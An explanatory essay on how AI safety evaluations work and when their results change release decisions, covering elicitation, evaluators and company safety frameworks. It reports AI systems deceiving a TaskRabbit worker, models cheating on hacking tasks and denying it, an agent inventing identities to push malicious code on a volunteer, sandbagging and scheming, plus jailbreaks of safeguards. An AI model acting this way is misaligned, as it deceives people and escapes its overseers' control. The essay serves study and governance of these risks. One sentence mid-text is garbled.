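# What AI safety evaluations are for, and when their results change decisions

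## What is a safety evaluation, and which decisions could it change?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, or of the protections around it, run to learn about a risk. The models discussed here are large, general-purpose ones such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. The same model can draft a letter, write software, answer questions about virology and, with the right tools, act as an agent, which means working through a long task on a computer without a person supervising each step. Models gain these abilities by training on vast amounts of data, rather than having each one programmed in, and developers often fail to predict them. The most direct way to find out whether a new model could break into a company's network is to build an imitation network and let the model try.

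Testing for severe harm took shape in 2023. Before then, most tests of language models measured things like bias, toxicity and truthfulness. In May of that year, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed adding tests for much larger risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and non-profits. They wanted developers to test both whether a model could cause such harm and whether it had any propensity to do so. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release, to see whether either could escape human control, earn money and run copies of itself. During the GPT-4 tests, the team had the model write deceptive messages to a worker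 on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. OpenAI and its outside testers also tried GPT-4 on hacking tasks and on buying certain chemicals.

### Capability, alignment and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network for such tests. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

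Some capability evaluations include human participants. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an uplift study as one in which testers compare how well people do a task with and without access to a model. The difference is the uplift. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes one such comparison. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for viral recovery (producing live virus in the laboratory), compared with a group who had only the internet.

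An alignment evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives people or exceeds its authority. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats the distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do as the most fundamental in the field. A model may be able to write malicious code but never do so unless asked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes an alignment evaluation in which AISI gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks and looked for cheating. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

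Shevlane and colleagues gave a good reason for expecting alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build. If a model responds that it has no objection to being shut down, testers learn how it answers that question, but very little about what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. To find that out, they need evidence from many different settings, including some designed to elicit misbehavior.

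A safeguard evaluation tests how well the protections around a model work. These include its training to refuse harmful requests, filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring of users and limits on access. Experts usually test these protections by attacking them. A technique that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse is called a jailbreak, and the effort an expert needs to find one is a rough measure of the protection. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI found that this took 40 times as much effort for one model as for another released six months earlier, but it also found weaknesses in every system it tested.

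Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it misbehaved on its own. A developer who wants to release such a model needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended.

One test can yield more than one kind of evidence. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic leaving a routine hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet without being told to. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI had set out to measure ability, but the test also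 produced evidence about behaviour. That evidence needs careful handling because some of the tasks had faulty instructions that made them look impossible to solve within the rules, and AISI could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise.

### Elicitation

A model may score low on a capability evaluation because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the testers' effort to rule out the second explanation through better prompts, useful tools, extra training and repeated attempts. Testers also remove obstacles. AISI switches off developers' filters for its hacking tests. Until the July incident, it also allowed open internet access in some of them, because a real attacker would have it.

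The computing budget also greatly affects results. Testers cap the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that an agent may use before they stop a run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how raising this cap changed the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from around 40 minutes at a cap of 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours at 50 million. No model could complete the 32-step network attack on a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no successes with the same models.

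The score from a capped test is thus a lower bound on what the model can do whenever performance is still climbing at the cap. The gap between the score and the model's full ability also seems to be growing, since AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do. The gains look largest where an agent can check its own work, whereas on a set of healthcare questions every model levelled off within its usual budget. Grey and Segerie make the general point that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but can never prove that it lacks one.

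If an alignment evaluation is meant to show how a model behaves by default, heavily prompting the model towards bad behaviour spoils the measurement. The test conditions should resemble ordinary use, or unusual situations that might really arise.

### Who runs the tests

Developers run most safety evaluations. They know how they built the model and have fuller access to it than anyone else. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could substitute for this internal testing, but they also wanted outside researchers and independent auditors to test models because developers have a stake in the results.

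METR, a non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals, is one such third-party evaluator and concentrates on how much models can do autonomously. Its published list of evaluations runs from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR takes no payment for evaluations but accepts free access to models from companies. It has tested some models, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without the developer's involvement. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in deceptive behaviour by models.

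Two governments have their own bodies that play a large role in safety evaluation. One is Britain's AISI, founded in November 2023, which studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, so it depends on companies' goodwill. That goodwill came into doubt in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models.

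Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI may since have changed its name. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers to an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

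### The decisions that a result could change

The earliest decision is whether to train a model at all. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test smaller or older models first, forecast what the planned model would be able to do, and keep testing at intervals during training. If the results were bad enough, the developer should delay or pause the run. It could then study the problem, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. They also advised companies not to promise customers a release date, since that would make a pause harder.

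The next decision is whether to deploy a model internally, which means using it inside the company that made it. Staff often use a new model on the company's own code well before the public sees it, and a model that inserts subtle flaws into that code could do damage without being released. This decision has received more attention lately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

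People usually have the release decision in mind, and it is seldom a plain yes or no. A company can release a model to a few customers first and widen access as evidence builds up. It can offer some functions to everyone and restrict others, such as advanced hacking, to vetted users. It can also add filters or monitoring. Governments may be involved too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a US executive order from June 2026 that set up voluntary, classified tests of hacking ability. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for access to it for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" receive it.

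A worrying result may also lead a developer to tighten security, because a thief who copies a dangerous model gets it without the filters. After release, new findings can lead a company to restrict a model further or withdraw it. Lawmakers can also act on results, by writing a rule in response to a particular finding or by requiring safety tests.

### From test result to action

Several steps separate a test result from any of these decisions. The result supports an estimate of the model's ability or tendency, which informs a judgement of risk. Someone then compares that judgement with a threshold, a level of danger at which stronger measures become necessary. Developers usually set their own thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks. The comparison leads to a decision, which leads to an action.

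AISI's hacking test shows how far an outside evaluator can go. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and from this AISI estimated that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether well-defended systems were in danger, because its imitation network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Anything further, including whether to release the model and to whom, was up to Anthropic.

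Each link in this chain can break:

1. Between result and estimate, testers may end up measuring their own set-up instead of the model: in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026)

Several things can go wrong between a safety test and the action it is meant to inform. The test's format can change the result: switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended versions has moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The test may also be too small or too artificial to support a judgement about the real danger. For rare categories of harm, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts the shortfall at three orders of magnitude. Weak testing can also leave a model on the wrong side of a risk threshold, so *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats thresholds as meaningful only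 alongside a rigorous capability evaluation. Even with a clear threshold, a company may never have settled what a bad result would oblige it to do. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators state in advance which outcomes trigger which actions. Finally, the measures a company chooses may arrive late or fail to work, as when experts defeat a new filter soon after its launch.

The first link has another weakness, which is specific to AI. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

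A result can still have an effect when a link is broken. Reassuring results change decisions too, and Shevlane and colleagues warned that trusting them too much could lead a company to release a risky model it would otherwise have held back.

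## What are evaluations meant to achieve?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when deciding whether to release a model. The people who run and promote these tests also hope they will get protections in place in time, push companies to build better ones, give lawmakers practices to copy, settle some of the arguments about how dangerous AI is, and keep the public informed. Each of these purposes requires something different from a test. A company can add a filter on suspicion alone, but it needs much stronger evidence to persuade a rival or a sceptical government to do the same.

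### Getting protections in place in time

Many of these hopes go back to the first safety frameworks. In September 2023, METR promoted an early form, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). "Scaling" here covers anything that makes AI systems more capable, such as a larger training run or better tools. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes an RSP as setting out what level of ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. The protections should always be stronger than the system's current abilities require, and evaluations warn the developer when that margin is shrinking.

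METR illustrated this with biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making one, its developer would need to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that could not prevent misuse would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to guard the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved.

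METR thought that someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who finds the worry overblown could both accept this arrangement, because development stops only if dangerous abilities actually appear. METR acknowledged that this argument assumes the tests are accurate. If a test misses a dangerous ability, development can continue past the danger point. METR also worried about tests that constantly raise false alarms.

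### Pushing companies to build safeguards

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, where he led the rewriting of its policy. In February 2026, he listed three goals he had had for these policies. One was to create "forcing functions", pressures that make a company work urgently on protections. A company that has publicly described an ability as unsafe without certain safeguards will be embarrassed if its model reaches that ability without them. Karnofsky thinks this pressure works even if the company could break its promise. It can also work before anyone has run the test, since engineers who expect the next model to reach that ability have a reason to start building the safeguards now.

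Anthropic (2026) put the same idea first in the four-part "theory of change" it published that month with version 3.0 of its policy, an account of how the policy was meant to work. The company had hoped that staff would treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models, and it reports that they did. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, Anthropic developed better classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It switched on the full set of protections in May 2025.

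Karnofsky's description of that work helps explain why a written policy might matter. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and worked with partner companies that also offer Claude to get them to run the same classifiers. Most of these people had other priorities, but a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a shared reason to cooperate.

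Anthropic and one of its employees are assessing their own policy here, and nobody can observe how the company would have behaved without one. Still, Karnofsky is fairly critical of the results. He is unsure whether such strong protection against jailbreaks was worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on preventing theft of the model weights drew people away from more ordinary security work. He now thinks a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable.

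### Giving lawmakers something to copy

Karnofsky also wanted companies to try out practices that governments could later require, as METR had hoped they would. Companies would learn from experience which tests to run, how often to run them and which protections each ability required. Lawmakers could then adopt the practices and hire people who had used them. METR never thought voluntary policies would be enough, and described them as a first step that companies could take quickly. Karnofsky hoped the policies would serve as a minimum for regulation if governments were keen to act, and as the best available protection if they were not.

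Part of Anthropic's theory of change is a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have stronger protections. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, company frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

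Developers' frameworks have influenced legislation to a degree, but lawmakers have mainly copied the practice of having a framework and publishing it. Karnofsky thinks they have not come close to requiring specific, demanding protections, or a pause under set conditions. He finds that governments are much more willing to require what developers already do.

Karnofsky also says that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. He thought a few companies far ahead of the rest might conceivably slow down a little, but none of his three goals depended on it. The documents from 2023 give pausing a larger role. METR's list of what a good policy needs includes whether the developer is prepared to pause if dangerous abilities exceed what its protections can handle. GovAI notes that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause in such a case, a commitment it has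 since dropped. Karnofsky is describing his own thinking, not METR's, and he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

This disagreement affects how we judge whether evaluations have succeeded. If they were meant to stop development when danger appeared, a long period without pauses counts against them, at least if some of the models were dangerous. The lack of pauses is very weak evidence either way if evaluations were meant to speed up work on safeguards.

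### Building agreement about the danger

Karnofsky's remaining goal was to help people reach a shared view of the risks and of what would reduce them. Many researchers were already interested in testing for dangerous abilities in 2023, but he wanted them to tie each test to a threat model, an explicit account of how an ability could lead to harm. A model's high score on a biology exam means little to a minister, but evidence that the model would help an amateur make a particular weapon is a reason to act.

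Anthropic expected its capability thresholds to matter to the whole industry. When it reached one, it would protect its own model and then use the evidence to press other companies and governments to act. The last part of its theory of change, "looking to the future", depended on this. Some of the protections it expected to need later, such as preventing misuse by other states, were probably beyond any single company, and it hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help. By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that little of the agreement it had hoped for had come about. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has one section of recommendations for the whole industry and separate sections on Anthropic's own plans.

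Evidence from outside testers may also persuade people who distrust a developer's own results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party tests as a way to check the company's safety claims, guard against blind spots and make its models' abilities and risks more transparent.

### Informing the public and directing research

Some evaluators mainly want to inform people outside the companies. METR publishes its work so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. It fears that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, and that events might then move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious. Decision-makers might not foresee the danger, or might foresee it but fail to coordinate. METR wants to provide early warnings and ways to verify what developers are doing about the risks.

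The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar role inside government, and says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. By comparing successive models on the same test, its trend reports can show officials how fast an ability is growing and roughly how long they have to prepare, which no single test could do. According to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the findings inform policy, feed into talks with companies and national security bodies, and help companies consider risk when they deploy models. AISI also wants to show the public proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI, which has more to do with the government's reputation than with any decision.

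Researchers use evaluations to decide what to work on. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Harry Mayne suggests thinking of evaluations as producing a list of threats. A threat goes on the list once someone shows that a model can carry it out. Researchers then estimate its severity from how often the behaviour would occur in realistic use, how hard it is to elicit and how much damage it would do. With those estimates, people can put limited time and money where they will reduce risk the most.

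On this account, a misleading test does harm even if no company looks at it. Mayne's example is a test for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. If the model behaved badly only because it was following the instructions in the scenario, reporting a strong tendency to scheme would draw researchers away from more serious problems. Some people in the field reply that alarming demonstrations are still useful because they attract money and talent. Mayne expects that they attract more of both than they misdirect, but thinks this reply leaves out several drawbacks. Funders may stop believing the warnings, the new money tends to keep going to the threat that attracted it, and researchers cannot tell whether they are making progress without reliable measurements.

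### Making it cheaper to trust someone

A test can also change what a developer builds in the first place. Vojtěch Kovařík, a computer scientist who works on game theory, treats evaluation as one of several tools, along with contracts, penalties and reputation, that help people cooperate without fully trusting each other. He measures a test's usefulness by how much easier it makes a good outcome to achieve.

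He imagines a customer who wants a company's robot to deliver a valuable parcel but fears that the company has programmed it to steal. The company could offer a guarantee, but it would have to outweigh the temptation to steal the parcel. Paying a programmer to check the robot's code is far cheaper. But a customer who expects an honest robot will be tempted to skip the check and save the fee, and a company that knows this will sometimes send a robot that steals. The customer can solve this problem by committing to the check, for instance by paying the programmer in advance and showing the company the receipt. The company then does best by sending an honest robot every time.

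If this carries over to AI, a government that reliably tested every model and blocked the ones that failed could have a large effect even if every model passed. The effect depends on the government being able to commit to running the test properly and acting on the result, and on the test being hard to fool. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that testers have to allow for AI systems that reason strategically.

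### A worked example: when is a test worth running?

Several of these purposes depend on someone acting differently because of a result. In decision theory, information has value to a decision-maker only if at least one possible finding would change their choice. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) applies this principle to a company whose AI agent conducts job interviews. If the company has no capacity for repairs, or has already set its repair schedule, evaluating the agent has no value, however many interviews reviewers watch. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a company cannot judge its testing budget separately from its budget for acting on the results. Their paper is about the reliability of an ordinary product, but the same logic applies to severe risks.

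In this example with invented numbers, a company has a new model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100. Adding safeguards removes the harm completely but causes a loss of 5. Without a test, the company should add safeguards, because the certain loss of 5 is smaller than the expected loss of 10 (10% of 100) from releasing the model unprotected.

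Now suppose the company can run a test that flags 80% of dangerous models but also 20% of safe ones, and it adds safeguards only if the test flags the model. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would flag 80 of the dangerous ones and 180 of the safe ones, so the company would add safeguards to 260 models and release 20 dangerous ones without them. Per model, safeguards would cost an average of 1.3 and harm would average 2, for a total of 3.3. That is 1.7 less than the company would lose by always adding safeguards, so it should pay at most 1.7 per model for the test.

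The table also includes a weaker test, which catches only 50% of dangerous models and still flags 20% of safe ones.

| What the company does | Expected harm | Expected cost of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases without safeguards | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always adds safeguards | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Follows the test that catches 80% | 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Follows the test that catches 50% | 5 | 1.15 | 6.15 |

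A company that understood the weaker test would ignore it. Safeguards are worth their price whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, because 5% of 100 is 5. A pass on the 80% test lowers that chance from 10% to about 2.7%, so the company can skip the safeguards. A pass on the 50% test lowers it only to about 6.5%, so the company should add safeguards whatever the result. With these numbers, a test has to catch more than about 62% of dangerous models to have any value.

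The outcome is worse if the company believes it has the 80% test but really has the 50% one. It then releases every model that passes, expecting to lose 3.3, but loses 6.15, which is more than the 5 it would have lost with no test. This is the false assurance that Shevlane and colleagues warned about, and weak elicitation can cause it.

If the company will release the model without safeguards whatever the test result, the expected loss stays at 10, even with a perfect test.

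In the table, the good test lowers the total loss only by saving the company money on safeguards for safe models. It raises the expected harm from 0 to 2, because the company would otherwise have protected every model. If the company starts out less worried, the test reduces expected harm instead. Suppose the chance of danger is 2%. Without a test, the company would release the model without safeguards, with an expected harm of 2. If it follows the 80% test, the expected harm falls to 0.4, and the total loss, including safeguards, falls from 2 to 1.46. So a test prevents the most harm when the company would otherwise have released the model without safeguards.

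Whether a test is worth using also depends on what safeguards cost. If they cost 1 instead of 5 in the earlier example with a 10% chance of danger, always adding them costs 1, while following the good test costs 2.26, so the company should skip the test and protect everything. Zhang and Esposito similarly find that a company that can repair everything at no cost has no need to find out what is broken. A forcing function that led engineers to develop very cheap safeguards could therefore make the original test unnecessary.

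### What the example leaves out

The example has only one decision-maker, who counts all of the harm. In practice, much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. If the company expected to bear only 30 of the 100, its expected loss from releasing without safeguards would be 3, so it would prefer that to paying 5 for safeguards. A published result can be useful even if the developer ignores it, because customers can avoid the model, a government can intervene, and another company can strengthen its own filters before its next model reaches the same level.

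Tests can also help with research even when they don't decide whether a model is released. *From More to Better* (2026), which discusses evaluation of AI products more generally, gives the example of a test on one debugging task. The test can help developers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent, but whether that weakness should block a launch depends on how often users run into it and how serious the consequences are. Similarly, a test that measures how often a model deceives people can show researchers whether a new training method has helped, even if the company never considered holding the model back.

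Finally, a result can inform decisions about later models. If a model nearly completes a dangerous task, its developer can better judge how soon to have protections ready for the next one. But this evidence goes out of date. For the interview agent, Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about its reliability was as large as the biggest difference they had seen between software updates. They call this figure imprecise because it rests on a handful of sudden changes, and it should not be applied directly to tests for severe risks. Still, developers now replace their leading models every few months, so a result may soon describe a model that few people use and be useful mostly as one more point on the trend.

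## How is a result supposed to become a decision?

Developers set out in their safety frameworks how test results should lead to decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of these frameworks. In most of them, the company describes a dangerous level of ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises stronger protections once a model reaches it. The hard part of these if-then commitments is usually working out whether a model has reached that level and who gets to decide.

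OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow an imagined result from start to finish.

### An imagined hacking result at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model that seems unusually good at hacking. Hacking is one of three areas that OpenAI's framework covers, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI chose these areas because it could identify how each might lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework's procedure applies to every leading model the company plans to release, and to agents that only staff will use if they are much more capable than earlier ones.

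The model first goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals, and they give it the best tools available. For example, if the indicative threshold is 60% of a set of hacking challenges, a model that solves 75% has passed it.

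The challenges only stand in for real attacks, so the score does not yet settle whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior people from across the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside evaluator. In this case the group asks for a deep dive, and over several weeks the experts find that the model can break into reasonably well-defended company networks on its own. It also finds some previously unknown flaws in tougher systems, but there it often needs a person to suggest where to look.

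The group now has to place the model on a two-level scale. A model rates High for hacking if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by running whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

The Critical level is much higher. A model reaches it if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world ..." without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches the Critical level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

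The imagined model is clearly High. Whether it is also Critical depends on how many systems count as "many" and whether a hint from an expert counts as human help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence on such questions, including how good the tests were, instead of applying a formula. This seems sensible, since with a rigid cut-off a badly designed test could by itself block or allow a release. It also means two careful people could read the same Capabilities Report and reach different answers.

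If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must protect it against theft and have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If it reaches High for hacking, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own before staff use it on a large scale. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate.

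### From capabilities to safeguards

If the group settles on High, staff turn from the model to the protections around it. They write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimates the risk that would remain.

On misuse, OpenAI might argue in the report that attackers cannot get dangerous help out of the model, that monitors would catch them before they did too much damage, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Each claim needs different evidence. To support the first, testers could measure how much effort an expert needs to find a jailbreak. To support the second, they could try to open many accounts without being noticed, or time how long staff take to fix a known weakness.

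A separate set of claims covers a model that causes harm without anyone asking it to. OpenAI could argue that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it has no access to the systems it would need. The 2025 framework requires this evidence only once a model has reached High or Critical in one of the three areas, so a model that deceives its testers but scores modestly at hacking and biology would not trigger the requirement.

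The Safety Advisory Group reads the Safeguards Report and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger protections or narrower access. It must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as a clear improvement on the previous one, but objects that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism seems right to me about the last step.

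The earlier steps specify fairly precisely who must produce which document, but a company could follow all of them and still accept a risk that most outsiders would reject.

### Who has the last word

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot delay a launch by withholding its view. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any disagreement among them.

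The board's Safety and Security Committee is above them and can ask for reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision where it thinks this necessary, but a release does not need its approval. The board therefore acts as a check on the chief executive only if it steps in.

Employees have a smaller role. They can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for going ahead.

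For the imagined model, the Safety Advisory Group might recommend limiting access to vetted security professionals for the first few months. The procedure would allow the chief executive either to accept that recommendation or to decide that the filters are good enough and release the model to everyone immediately.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite, prompted by models approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version.

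The delay matters because the 2025 text is least detailed about Critical models, which is where OpenAI now needs it most. OpenAI had no Critical models when it wrote the text, and it expected to update the framework before it had one. Astra reached that level before the update, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates it Critical for hacking. The rule for Critical models is to stop until the company has specified adequate protections, so OpenAI had to work out the standard for those protections when it already had a model to apply it to.

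Other documents fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties and leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the company's own approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is more important for decisions. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises it in detail.

OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages:

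| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

At OpenAI, a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Moving from research to internal deployment is a big step because the model gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code. Before that step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. If the evidence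 isn't good enough, the company may stop training or hold back a release.

Compared with the 2025 framework, this gives alignment evaluations a clearer place and puts a decision point before staff start using a model. But the Safety Advisory Group's role is vaguer. According to 日本時事新聞, it "may" check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

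Anthropic used to have a procedure much like OpenAI's. When a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to apply a fixed set of stronger safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, relies more on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the risk from all its deployed models together. Capability thresholds remain, but they are now part of a wider argument about how much danger the company is creating.

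This has an advantage over judging one model at a time. Two models that each look acceptable could be more worrying together, for instance if one is good at hacking and the other has weak filters. But a broad estimate relies more on judgement than a test score does, so it matters who checks it. Version 3.2 gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose Anthropic's board. The Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings, but these powers do not let it veto a release. Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even where the policy does not require it.

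The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls dangerous levels of capability "critical capability levels". Testers run early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold below the critical level, so that the company has time to prepare before a model reaches it. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the developers must write a safety case, and the company can't release the model generally until an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. As at the other two companies, the people who judge the evidence work for the company that wants to release the model.

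An early warning depends on an accurate forecast. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin large enough to cover sixfold scaling between tests. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that current techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. It also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

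The companies also set different thresholds. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would fit into one. OpenAI has two tests for its Critical level. One is a research agent of superhuman ability, and the other is a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. A model that doubled the pace of research could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and remain below OpenAI's Critical level. A team can't measure either threshold in a few hours of testing, and it can confirm that a speed-up has lasted for months only after those months have passed.

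### Danger shown, or danger not ruled out

The imagined hacking model fell between High and Critical. How a company responds to such a result depends on where it puts the burden of proof. It could add protections only once the evidence shows the model is dangerous, or add them unless the evidence shows the model is safe.

OpenAI's written procedure does not firmly choose between the two, but in August 2026 the company took the more cautious course with Astra. Astra's early test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not "rule out" the Critical level, so it tightened security around the model without waiting for a firm finding. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them.

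The example from the previous section, in which 10% of models are dangerous, illustrates how much depends on this choice. A model that the better test flags has about a 31% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes has about a 2.7% chance.

A model that passes this test still has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, and a flagged model has a 31% chance, so the test affects the decision only if the company's threshold for adding safeguards is between those two figures. At a threshold of 50%, the company wouldn't add safeguards even to a flagged model, and at 1% it would add them even to a model that passes. With the costs in that example, the right threshold was 5%.

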